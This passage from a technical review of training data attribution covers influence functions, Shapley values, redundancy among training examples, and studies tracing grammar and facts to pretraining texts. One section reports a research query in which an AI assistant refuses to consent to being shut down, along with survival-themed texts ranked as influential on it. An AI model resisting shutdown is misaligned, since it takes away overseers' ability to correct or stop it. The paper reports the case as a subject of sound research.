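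Attribution over a window of training leaves out the effect of earlier data, which can be large. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either, and then trained both on the same arithmetic for 800 steps. The model pretrained on code solved 130 problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. Estimates for windows within the arithmetic phase had an LDS of 0.995 or higher for both models, but they didn't include the pretraining data that caused this difference.

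### Rankings that hold for one run

Even an accurate ranking may apply to only one run. Lee and colleagues compared four windows that used the same blocks of text but differed in batch size, optimizer or the constant inside the square root. Rank correlations between the windows' scores ranged from −0.010 to 0.091. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

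The effect of a block within one run is real, as the single-run view holds, and the derivative can predict it. But if a block helps in one run and hurts in the next, its score mostly reflects the run, as those who study averages over many runs argue. A developer who deletes the most harmful blocks and trains again with new settings should expect little benefit from having chosen those particular blocks.

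Patterns across families of data were more stable. In the first three windows, worked examples and primitive facts were 1.9 to 2.8 times as common in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the training text overall. Web text was less than a quarter as common in both groups as in the training text. The same pattern appeared when the seed, batch size or optimizer was changed.

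Lee and colleagues tested whether this predicts what happens when a family is missing. They started from the checkpoint where the skill was just appearing and trained for eight passes with 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks removed, using three seeds for each removal. A family's lift in the table is its share of the most helpful or most harmful blocks divided by its share of the text.

| Blocks removed | Problems solved, average | Helpful lift | Harmful lift |
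|---|---|---|---|
| All worked examples | 0 | 2.64 | 2.43 |
| All primitive facts | 126 | 2.14 | 2.16 |
| All code traces | 139 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| All verbal procedures | 143.7 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| Random blocks | 148 | – | – |

Removing families with higher lifts did more damage. With only four families, the two orders would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. The harmful lifts also rank the families in the same order as the helpful ones, so the lifts don't show whether removing a family will help or hurt. The usual first-order prediction is the sum of a family's scores, but the average score for each family was close to zero and changed sign between windows. These averages did not indicate that removing the worked examples would prevent the model from learning the skill.

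This comparison is a hard test of the estimate, because the deletion experiment removed far more data, over a far longer period, than the window used to make the estimate. Worked examples also share the format of the test problems, so removing them may have prevented the model from learning how to present an answer as well as how to calculate it. Removing web text raised the score to 163, but it also increased the proportion of arithmetic in the training data from 50% to 57%, which could explain the improvement.

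### Checks, and a test at larger scale

The table lists the main conditions under which first-order estimates are wrong, along with checks for them. Most of the checks use only the original run, and none requires retraining without the data.

| Condition | Resulting error | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples per parameter | Effects come out too small, and sets may be in the wrong order | Leverage, for models such as logistic regression |
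| No curvature correction, or a crude one | On GPT-2 small, an LDS of 0.058 without curvature and 0.312 with it | Multiply the solution by the Hessian and see whether the original gradient comes back |
| Formula for the wrong optimizer | On GPT-2, a correlation of 0.480 instead of 0.842 | Read the training configuration |
| High learning rate or many later steps | On Llama 3.2-1B, a fall from 0.665 to 0.276 as the rate rises | The error proxy, which has worked on MNIST |
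| A full pretraining run | Overflow, and near-chance LDS after clipping | Track the growth of the gradient on the backward pass |
| A new seed or new settings | Block rankings with correlations below 0.1 | Score a second run on the full data and compare |

An estimate can pass a check and still be wrong. The clipped scores, for example, were finite but did not match the results of retraining. There is also no direct evidence that the estimates are right for the largest models. Li and colleagues computed scores for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, but retraining them on subsets of the data would have taken too much compute. Instead, they measured whether one more training step on the top-ranked examples made the query's answer more likely. This tests how the finished model responds to more training on those examples, so it can't show what the model would have been without them.

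To settle whether first-order estimates predict the effect of removing pretraining data, researchers could run complete pretraining many times on a model with about a billion parameters, using ordinary settings and tens of thousands of steps. They would choose the data to remove before computing any scores. Removing each of twenty random halves of the data would have effects large enough to stand out from the variation between seeds. Removing each of twenty random sets of 1% would test the small removals on which single-run methods have done best. With five seeds for each removal, and one run per seed on the full data, this makes 205 runs. If each run used 20 billion tokens, it would take $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 83 hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. All the runs together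 would take about 17,000 processor-hours, which a large laboratory could easily manage.

The same runs would test all three views. If influence functions failed in the past mainly because of poor solvers and noise, then accurately computed ones should predict the average change over seeds. If Bae and colleagues are right, influence functions should be much better at predicting the effect of a little further training of the finished model, which only a few short additional runs are needed to measure. A derivative that follows the whole run should predict the change for its own seed, if it can be computed without overflowing. If it can't predict that change even for the 1% removals, the only way to find out how a fully pretrained model depended on its data would be to train it again.

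## Whether removing single examples misses redundant and joint causes

Removing one training example at a time can miss what a model learned from, even if unlimited retraining eliminates estimation error. A nearest-neighbour classifier shows this with no estimates or randomness. Suppose its training set has five photographs. Two are identical pictures of a cat, A and B, which closely resemble the query, and the other three show dogs, which resemble it less. The classifier gives the query the label of the most similar photograph, so it answers "cat". Removing either A or B doesn't change the answer, because the other remains, but removing both changes it to "dog".

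Let the score $v$ be 1 when the answer is "cat" and 0 when it is "dog". A and B each have a leave-one-out effect of 0, as do the dog photographs, but removing A and B together changes the score by $-1$. Someone who read a list of all five leave-one-out effects would see only zeros and might conclude that the answer didn't depend on the training data. Citing 2026 work by Patel and colleagues, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that even an exactly computed leave-one-out effect is prone to miss what a group of examples does together.

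### Causes with a back-up

Philosophers use cases like this as counterexamples to the simple counterfactual account of causation. In overdetermination, two causes both operate, and each is enough to produce the effect. If two marksmen hit a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, he would still have died if only one of them had fired. In preemption, one cause produces the effect before another can. If a stone shatters a bottle just before a second stone would have hit it, the first stone broke the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without it.

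The two identical photographs overdetermine the answer. If B resembled the query slightly less than A, the classifier would use A, and B would only be a backup. Both leave-one-out effects would still be 0.

Neural networks can have the same problem, because a document changes a model little once the model has learned the same content from another document. For example, suppose a model is a single number $\theta$, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ and a learning rate of 1, and is trained from 0 on two documents that both have $x = 4$. The first step moves $\theta$ to 4, where the gradient for the second document is zero, so the second step doesn't change $\theta$. Without the first document, the second would have moved $\theta$ to 4 instead. Both leave-one-out effects are therefore 0, but without both documents $\theta$ stays at 0. Differentiating through the run doesn't help, because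 the exact derivative with respect to each document's weight is also 0. TracIn's sum of pushes attributes the whole change to the first document, which correctly describes what happened in the run but not what would have happened without that document.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of causation built to handle such cases. The definition uses structural equations, which state how each variable depends on others. Roughly, $c$ is a cause of $e$ if $e$ depends on $c$ once we set some other variables to suitable values. Photograph A counts as a cause because the answer depends on A once B is removed. By restricting which variables we may change and adding variables for the intermediate steps, we can distinguish the stone that hit from the stone that came too late. To distinguish A from its back-up in the same way, we would have to know which photograph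 the classifier looked up. Retraining can't reveal that, because the answer for any given subset of the data is the same whether the classifier looked up A or the back-up.

### Three scores for the same pair

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. *Data Shapley* (2019) applies it to training data. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ examples that share the credit and $v(S)$ the score after training on the subset $S$. The value of example $i$ is

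$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the average change in the score when example $i$ joins the training set, if the examples join one by one in random order. If the dog photographs are in the training set throughout, only A and B share the credit. When A joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. When B joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and A adds nothing. The two orders are equally likely, so A and B each get 1/2.

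*Data Shapley* measures a model's overall performance, but the formula applies equally to a single output. In game theory, this formula is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never changes the score gets nothing, and when two scores are added, each member's share of the sum is the sum of its two shares. Leave-one-out effects fail the first condition, since A and B each get 0 when the total is 1.

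Degree of responsibility answers a different question. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the observation that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 victory. They define the degree as

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the factor in question. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six voters already decides the result, so $k$ is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides first, so it is 1/6. Photograph A becomes decisive once we remove B, so $k$ is 1 and the degree is 1/2, and the same holds for B.

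The two halves agree here only by coincidence. Suppose the classifier takes a majority vote among the three most similar photographs instead of using only one. The nearest three are A, B and a dog, so it still answers "cat". But if we remove either A or B, another dog moves into the top three and the answer becomes "dog", so the model now needs both photographs to answer "cat".

| | One neighbour: either cat is enough | Three neighbours: both cats are needed |
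|---|---|---|
| Drop in score without A; without B | 0; 0 | 1; 1 |
| Drop in score without both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2; 1/2 | 1/2; 1/2 |
| Degrees of responsibility | 1/2; 1/2 | 1; 1 |

The Shapley value measures a photograph's credit for a prediction, averaged over the training sets it might have joined. That average is the same whether either photograph is enough for the prediction or both are necessary. Responsibility measures how close the actual situation was to one in which the photograph alone decided the answer. When both photographs are necessary, leave-one-out effects and responsibility explain the prediction more informatively than the Shapley value does. When either is enough, only the leave-one-out effect is misleading. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing payments, because its shares add up to the total.

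All three scores assume that we know what was in the training set and how the classifier works. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a related measure, degree of blame, for people who lack this knowledge. For example, suppose ten marksmen fire, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10, the responsibility he should expect to have. An investigator who knew that the training set contained one of ten versions of a file, but not which one, could score the versions in the same way.

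In their survey, Deng and colleagues group the Shapley value with other scores that average an example's effect over subsets of the training data but weight the subsets differently. The leave-one-out effect puts all the weight on the full dataset, while Data Banzhaf weights every subset equally. If there are three copies of the cat and any one is enough, each copy gets 1/3 by Shapley. Each gets 1/4 by Banzhaf, because a copy has an effect only when the other two are absent, and only one of the four subsets of those two is empty.

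Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) notes that it often takes exponential time, and twenty examples already have about a million subsets. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* keeps the number of subsets small by using eight groups of facts, two of which teach the same relation. It reports training a model made of seven small tables on all 256 combinations of these groups with three seeds each, or 768 trainings. Thirty groups would require about a billion trainings for one seed.

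### Why single scores don't add up

Removing sets of examples is an obvious alternative to removing them one at a time. But adding up single scores can underestimate the effect of removing a set, as it did for the 3 and the 10, and the same happens with copies. Replacing the 2 in the earlier four numbers with another 10 gives the training set 1, 3, 10 and 10, whose best fit is 6. Removing one 10 lowers the fit to 4.67, a change of $-1.33$. Removing both 10s lowers it to 2, a change of $-4$, but the two exact single effects add up to only $-2.67$, and the influence estimates add up to only $-2$.

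Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the size of this shortfall for least squares. If a training example has leverage $h$ and appears $c$ times, removing all the copies has

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For the two 10s, $h$ is 1/4, so the ratio is $1.5/0.5 = 3$. It has no upper limit, because the denominator approaches zero as $h$ approaches $1/c$. At that point the copies alone hold some part of the fit in place, much as the two cat photographs hold the answer.

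Hu and colleagues call this amplification. Effects can also cancel. In one of their examples, removing the two points with the largest positive individual effects changes the prediction less than removing just one of them. Removing the first point can move the fit to the other side of the second, so removing the second then pushes the prediction back.

Both problems matter when someone wants the set of a given size whose removal has the largest effect. The standard shortcut is to take the examples with the highest individual scores. Hu and colleagues prove that this can fail in linear regression even when each example's individual effect is exactly right. In their illustration, the most influential pair is two similar points with high leverage, not the two points with the largest individual effects. An adaptive method removes the top example, recalculates all the scores and then chooses the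 next. This selected more influential sets in regression, classification and small neural networks. But with the two cat photographs, all five scores are 0 in the first round, so the method has no effect to start from and would find the pair only if it happened to pick a cat.

The evidence for summing single-example estimates is better than these examples suggest, at least for ranking groups. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh and colleagues, 2019) examined large groups, including all the examples labelled by one rule or written by one crowdworker. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) describes the correlation Koh and colleagues found between predicted and actual effects as surprisingly strong, and adds that they mainly studied linear classifiers. The predicted sizes of the effects were less accurate. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite the same work as finding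 that the effect of a related group is generally at least the sum of its members' effects.

The LDS uses random subsets, which are a particularly easy test. Gunn mentions an argument that adding up scores should work well for them. One reason is that a random removal seldom takes out every copy of anything. Dropping half the data at random removes both cat photographs about a quarter of the time, while dropping 1% removes both about once in 10,000 times. MAGIC could therefore miss most of the redundancy in a dataset and still get the nearly perfect scores it gets on 1% removals.

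Several methods add a correction for interactions. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the estimated parameter shift $\delta_T$ for removing a set $T$ and include the curvature of the query:

$$\Delta_T(q) \approx \nabla f^\top \delta_T + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_T^\top\, \nabla^2 f\; \delta_T.$$

Since $\delta_T$ is a sum over examples, the second term contains a product for every pair. Suppose the query is the loss on a new number, 6, which equals the original fit. The gradient is then zero, so the ordinary estimate for removing both 10s is also zero. The estimated shift is $-2$, which makes the second term 2, half of it from the two 10s separately and half from the pair. The true rise is 8. The second term includes an effect that the ordinary estimate misses, but it is too small because the estimated shift is too small. *On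 Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) corrects the shift instead, though according to Heo and colleagues this works less well on non-linear models.

On six combinations of dataset and model, up to a nine-layer image network, the estimates of Heo and colleagues matched the ranking of actual group removals substantially better than plain sums did. In a logistic regression, their correction term for a pair of examples is proportional to the product of the model's errors on the two. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on both, that product is 0.0001. The correction for two copies of a thoroughly learned example will therefore be very small, even though sets of copies are exactly what single removals miss.

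A group's total score can also hide differences among its members' scores. Four examples with scores of 0 and four with scores of 3, 3, −3 and −3 both add up to zero. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting half the variance of the scores, which is 0 for the first group and 4.5 for the second. They find that the group estimate tends to be less accurate when the scores vary more, but they measure its error against the PBRF rather than against retraining.

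### The smallest set that changes the answer

We can also choose a change in the prediction and look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would cause it. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) does this for flipping a yes-or-no prediction. For the one-neighbour classifier, the smallest set is A and B together, which a reader would recognise as the reason for "cat".

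If the smallest set of training examples whose removal flips a prediction has $m$ members, then removing any $m - 1$ of them leaves the prediction unchanged but makes the last one decisive. If only removals are allowed, each member therefore has a degree of responsibility of $1/m$.

The method in *How Many and Which Training Points* adds up the influence estimates of single examples until the total is large enough to flip the prediction, and returns nothing if the total never gets that large. It can miss a set that would flip the prediction when examples are redundant. Suppose a model fits the mean of 1, 3, 10 and 10, and answers "high" whenever that mean is above 3. The estimates predict the largest drop from removing both 10s, but only from 6 to 4, so the method finds no set. Retraining without the 10s actually gives a mean of 2, which flips the answer. When the method does return a set,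 we can check it with a single retraining, which is an advantage over a ranked list of scores, but this check can't show that no smaller set exists.

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) changes the labels of training examples instead of removing them. In the binary classifiers with convex losses that it tested, relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples could always flip a prediction. The size of the smallest such set was related to the model's predicted probability but provided information beyond it. The size also varied with the amount of label noise, so it gives some indication of how firmly the data supports an answer. The set may still be unwieldy as an explanation, because 2% of 10,000 examples is 200.

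### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

Attribution research usually assumes that only a small set of training examples is responsible for a given behaviour. *LMD3* (2024) calls the belief that specific examples cause a behaviour the "data attribution hypothesis", and points out that it depends on this assumption. Studies of grammar give reason to doubt the assumption for language models.

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studies phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which put "a" before a plural. Language models trained on text with no genuine instances of this construction still learned it, helped by related constructions in the text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern more widely. When researchers removed every sentence containing a construction and retrained the models, their judgements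 of grammaticality changed very little. In these cases, removing every direct example, let alone just one, misses most of what the model learned from.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for training sentences that help a language model learn a grammatical construction without containing it. They trained five small language models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested 15 grammatical phenomena with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each phenomenon, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for the grammatical version. They then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not contain the construction, retrained with the same starting parameters and data order, and tested the new model on pairs not used in the ranking.

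Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every phenomenon in all five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points and a range from 3.2 to 44.4. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, so the sentences weren't just generally useful. Spread evenly over 60,000 sentences, a 12-point drop is 0.0002 points per sentence, far too little for any leave-one-out experiment to detect.

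For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing the indirect evidence did more harm than removing 60,000 direct examples at random. The remaining direct examples may have made up for those removed. Dai and colleagues removed only one kind of evidence at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if both were removed. The largest drops also came from phenomena that the models had barely learned, including one on which they had only 31% accuracy to begin with.

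Indirect evidence isn't always enough for a model to learn how to use a word. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into the training text. Models learned how to use a word from sentences that showed the relevant pattern directly, but not from indirect examples. An invented word has few related words in the rest of the text, which may be why nothing could replace the direct examples.

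### Fifty documents for one fact

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues present a benchmark that varies redundancy while keeping other properties of the data fixed. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that state it. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, and separately added distractors, which are documents worded like the test question but about something else. They then measured recall, which for a fact stated in 50 documents is the share of those documents that an attribution method ranks in its top 50.

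With 50 invented functions, increasing the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 reduced TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Recall for EK-FAC influence functions fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and recall for the other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. Increasing the number of facts had less effect. BM25, a standard search method that compares words, did well in all these settings because each function had a distinctive name.

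Part of the problem is that the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the next token. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore counts for a hundredth of what it would without the factor. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the two changes together raised the recall of a simple gradient product from 0.01 to 1.00.

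A perfect leave-one-out method might also fail this benchmark. If 49 other documents state the same fact, removing one probably changes almost nothing, so its correct leave-one-out score is close to zero. The benchmark still counts all 50 as the right answer, since together they are the only source of the fact. The factor $1 - p$ belongs in an estimate of the leave-one-out effect, because training uses the smaller gradient. Dropping this factor makes the score a worse estimate of one document's effect but a better guide to the group's. Dropping it also improved results on a separate benchmark that involves retraining, by up to 4.9 times, which suggests that the groups it finds do affect the model.

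### Choosing the right set

Defenders of leave-out explanations reply that the zeros are correct. When thousands of pages state the moon's diameter, a score implying that the model's answer depends on any one of them would be false. If a website owner asks whether the model needed their page, the correct answer is no. On this view, anyone who wants to know where the model learned the figure is asking about all the pages that state it, and should remove them together. This fits Li and colleagues' rule that every score must specify the change to the data.

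*GUDA* (2026) studies how an image generator would behave if its training data had lacked a whole class of pictures or an artistic style. If an artist suspects that a model imitates their work, it is much more natural to ask about their whole style than about a single painting.

The reply successfully defends the counterfactual, since the effect of removing both cat photographs is also a leave-out effect, but it doesn't show how to find which set to remove. A dataset of 1,000 examples has about $10^{301}$ subsets, and even restricting the search to sets of exactly ten leaves about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$. Scores for single examples would normally narrow the search, but they are least informative when the examples are redundant. Searching for similar wording can find copies of a page, but it would have missed most of the indirect evidence for grammar.

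A set can also be too large. Removing A, B and a dog photograph changes the answer just as removing A and B does, so we should require that removing only part of the set would not change the answer. Several sets may pass this test. With three neighbours, A alone and B alone each pass, so a person shown only one of them would get a true but incomplete explanation.

How we group the data also affects the result. Suppose A and B came from different websites. If we remove one website at a time, neither has any effect, but if we remove one subject at a time, the cat pictures account for the whole answer. Shapley values also depend on the grouping. Suppose one publisher supplies two copies of a cat picture and another supplies one, and any one copy is enough for the answer. If we divide the credit among the copies, the first publisher gets 2/3 and the second gets 1/3. If we divide it between the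 publishers, each gets 1/2. A publisher could therefore increase its share by posting the same photograph again if credit is divided among copies.

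## Whether top-ranked training texts explain what a language model learned

People who investigate a language model usually score its training texts one at a time, read the top-ranked ones, and judge whether the model could have learned its behaviour from them. They seldom search over sets of texts or divide credit among them. The scores are usually influence estimates, which are often too large or too small, but the ranking can still be useful if the behaviour depended on the top-ranked texts.

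### Reading the list for a 52-billion-parameter model

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues produced the first lists of top-ranked training texts for large language models. The largest model previously analysed with influence functions was an image model with 300 million parameters. They reached 52 billion parameters by using EK-FAC instead of a slow iterative solver and by reusing each training gradient across dozens of queries.

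One query is a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked training texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were otherwise unrelated to it. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts shared the query's theme. In one, a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and in another, a man is close to dying of thirst in a desert.

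The list shows only that the stories about survival and the query have a theme in common, not that the model learned from those stories to resist being shut down. Testing whether the answer depended on the stories would require removing them and retraining the model. If a model of this size trains on 20 tokens per parameter, one run takes about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 225,000 hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Grosse and colleagues instead checked their scores against the PBRF, and they leave open how well the PBRF captures what they wanted to understand.

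Even if the researchers could have afforded to retrain the model without the top-ranked texts, the result would have been hard to interpret. They had searched only part of the pretraining data, so they probably missed more influential texts. The influence on a typical query was also spread over many texts, so removing the top few might have changed very little. And the scores covered only pretraining, while the assistant in the conversation had also been fine-tuned.

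### Removing a property and looking for it

In a test published in November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property in advance, removed every training sentence they could find that had it, and trained a second model on the rest. If the second model lacked an ability that the original had, the original must have learned it from the removed sentences. They then computed influence scores for the original model and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had been removed.

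They trained models of the GPT-2 type on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of text. Four of the properties were points of English grammar, which they tested with pairs of sentences that differ only in that point:

- **Quantifiers after "there are".** "There are few cars" is correct, but "There are all cars" is not.
- **Reflexives.** "The boy hurt himself" is correct, but "The boy hurt herself" is not.
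- **Negative polarity items**, which are words such as "anymore" that need a negation or something similar. "I'm not playing anymore" is correct, but "I'm playing anymore" is not.
- **Question words kept with their noun.** "Which girls ran?" is correct, but "Which ran girls?" is not.

A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. Sindlinger and colleagues computed precision only on pairs that the original model passed and the second model failed. They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the results for the largest model. K-FAC and TrackStar correct for curvature in different ways, and GradSim doesn't correct for it.

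| Property | Accuracy before and after removal | Pairs lost | K-FAC precision | TrackStar precision | GradSim precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" quantifiers | 98.1%, 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 | 85.5% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0%, 54.0% | 33 of 100 | 50.9% | 45.2% | 34.5% |
| Question words | 58.7%, 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 | 50.4% | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Reflexives | 75.0%, 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 | 30.3% | 20.1% | 11.9% |

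The best result, 86% for "there are" quantifiers, covers only a small part of what the model knew, since the second model still passed 912 of the 981 pairs that the original had passed. The filter may have left similar sentences in the training data, because a manual check found that it caught only 78% of the sentences it should have. The model may also have learned the rule from other constructions.

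On the reflexives, the second model failed 354 pairs that the original passed, but it also passed 103 that the original failed. Removing reflexives should not teach a model to use them, so some of these changes probably come from chance. The two models had the same starting parameters but read their data in different orders, and each was trained only once. Some of the 354 new failures may therefore not be due to the removal.

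For reflexives and question words, precision was only slightly higher on the pairs Sindlinger and colleagues counted as learned than on the other pairs. This suggests the scores partly reflect whether a sentence shares a construction with the query, even when the model's answer did not depend on that construction.

Plain word matching with BM25 compared well with the influence methods on two of the four properties. Its precision was 100% on reflexives, because a search that contrasts "himself" with "herself" returns sentences containing "himself". It was about as good as the best influence method on question words and worse on the other two properties. The contrast requires an incorrect version of each query, which an investigator usually doesn't have. Without it, the influence scores still worked for "there are" quantifiers and question words, but not for the other two properties.

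### The texts that ranked highly without the property

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were more loosely relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help, since it also links a pronoun to an earlier noun. For negative polarity items, some had a negation but no such item. When the top sentences did have the target property, they usually contained the very word from the query, as happened 96% of the time for reflexives.

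Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues used statements that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. They removed every sentence that contained both names, and also sentences that contained only one if that name was fairly rare. They did this for two models, one trained on Wikipedia and one on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text.

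| Training text | Facts known before removal | Still known after removal | Lost | Highest precision among the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 113 | 61 | 52 | 35% |
| Wikipedia | 659 | 398 | 261 | 26% |

Both models still got more than half of the known facts right. This suggests that they didn't need sentences naming both the subject and the answer to get many of these facts right. However, the filter may have missed some forms of the names, and a model choosing from a list of candidates can sometimes guess correctly.

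On Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. The precision figures count a sentence with one name as a miss, but the filter had removed many such sentences, and their absence may have helped erase the fact. So 26% probably understates how often top-ranked sentences mattered. It is also far above chance, since the sentences about any one fact were a small share of the five million or more ranked.

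About 22% of the top-ranked sentences had no verb, such as a dateline giving a city and a date, and these are harder to defend. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute them to unit normalization, which divides each gradient by its length so that texts with large gradients don't dominate the list. Suppose the query's gradient is $(1, 0)$, a long article's gradient is $(6, 8)$ and a dateline's is $(1, 0)$. The dot products with the query's gradient are 6 and 1, so the article ranks first. After normalization they are 0.6 and 1, so the dateline ranks first, even though the original estimate gives the article six times the effect. Normalization removes one kind of irrelevant text but can introduce another, and the scores no longer estimate how large an effect leaving a text out would have.

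### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in a larger study of the same question, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and used each method to rank every passage for each of 5,415 facts. They then used another model to judge whether any of a method's top ten passages stated the fact. They also measured how much one further training step on each of these passages raised the probability of the right answer.

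| Method | Facts stated in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares texts by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient product | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient product with unit normalization | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The search methods, which don't use the model, were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that affect the model's answer. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a similar difficulty in a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues, who used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In that study, documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

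A model may not have learned a fact from a passage that states it. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the model had to name the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, and the top-ranked passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. A model that connects Amsterdam, or a Dutch-looking name, with the Dutch language can answer correctly without training on any text that states which language he spoke. Suppose it gives "Dutch" a probability of 0.90 after training on everything, and 0.88 after training without the one page that states his native language. Then it would have given the same answer without that page.

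A page that states a fact can have little influence if the model had already learned that fact elsewhere. Grosse and colleagues found that a text's influence falls almost to zero when its key phrases appear in the opposite order from the query. A page that names a city and then its country may therefore have little influence when the query names the country first, although a human reader would learn the same fact from either order.

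Chang and colleagues found many passages that seemed to help without stating the fact. About 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer's name, which might make the model more likely to produce that name in general. Others had no visible connection to the question. For a question about where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. The share of top passages that stated the fact also fell for the most common facts, perhaps because the model had learned these early and their gradients had almost vanished by the end of training. If so, passages stating these facts may well have taught them to the model, but the score failed to rank those passages highly.

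The lists also helped explain some apparent mistakes. Of 1,592 answers that the evaluation marked wrong, 28.5% had a top-ranked passage that supported them. Many turned out to be correct alternatives. For example, the model answered that Ricky Gervais is an actor when the expected answer was comedian.

### A single training step in place of retraining

The last column of the table shows results from the tail-patch test, which Chang and colleagues used because retraining would have taken too much compute. They train the finished model for one step on a single retrieved passage, using the pretraining settings, and measure the change in the probability of the answer. They average this change over the top ten passages and all the queries.

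The test is closely related mathematically to the scores it is meant to check. The effect of one small gradient step is approximately proportional to the gradient product, as in TracIn. TrackStar's score is a corrected version of that product, so it has an advantage over word matching in this test. If the steps are small, a good result mainly confirms that the gradients predict the effect of a small step.

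The tail-patch test can also give zero for the only text that taught the model something, as it would for the example behind the prediction of 3 in the earlier two-parameter model. And it can give a high score to a text that was never in the training data. Chang and colleagues ran one version of the test on Wikipedia sentences instead of the C4 passages that the model had learned from. Sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, and those chosen by TrackStar raised it by 0.90%. These scores measure how much the sentences would change the model now, so they don't identify the texts that taught it the fact.

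*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) checked a similar test against retraining. Its method, DABGO, reverses the usual calculation by starting from a sentence that the model generated. It trains one copy of the model to make the sentence more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks the training texts by how much their loss differs between the two copies. The paper tested DABGO on two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books from Project Gutenberg.

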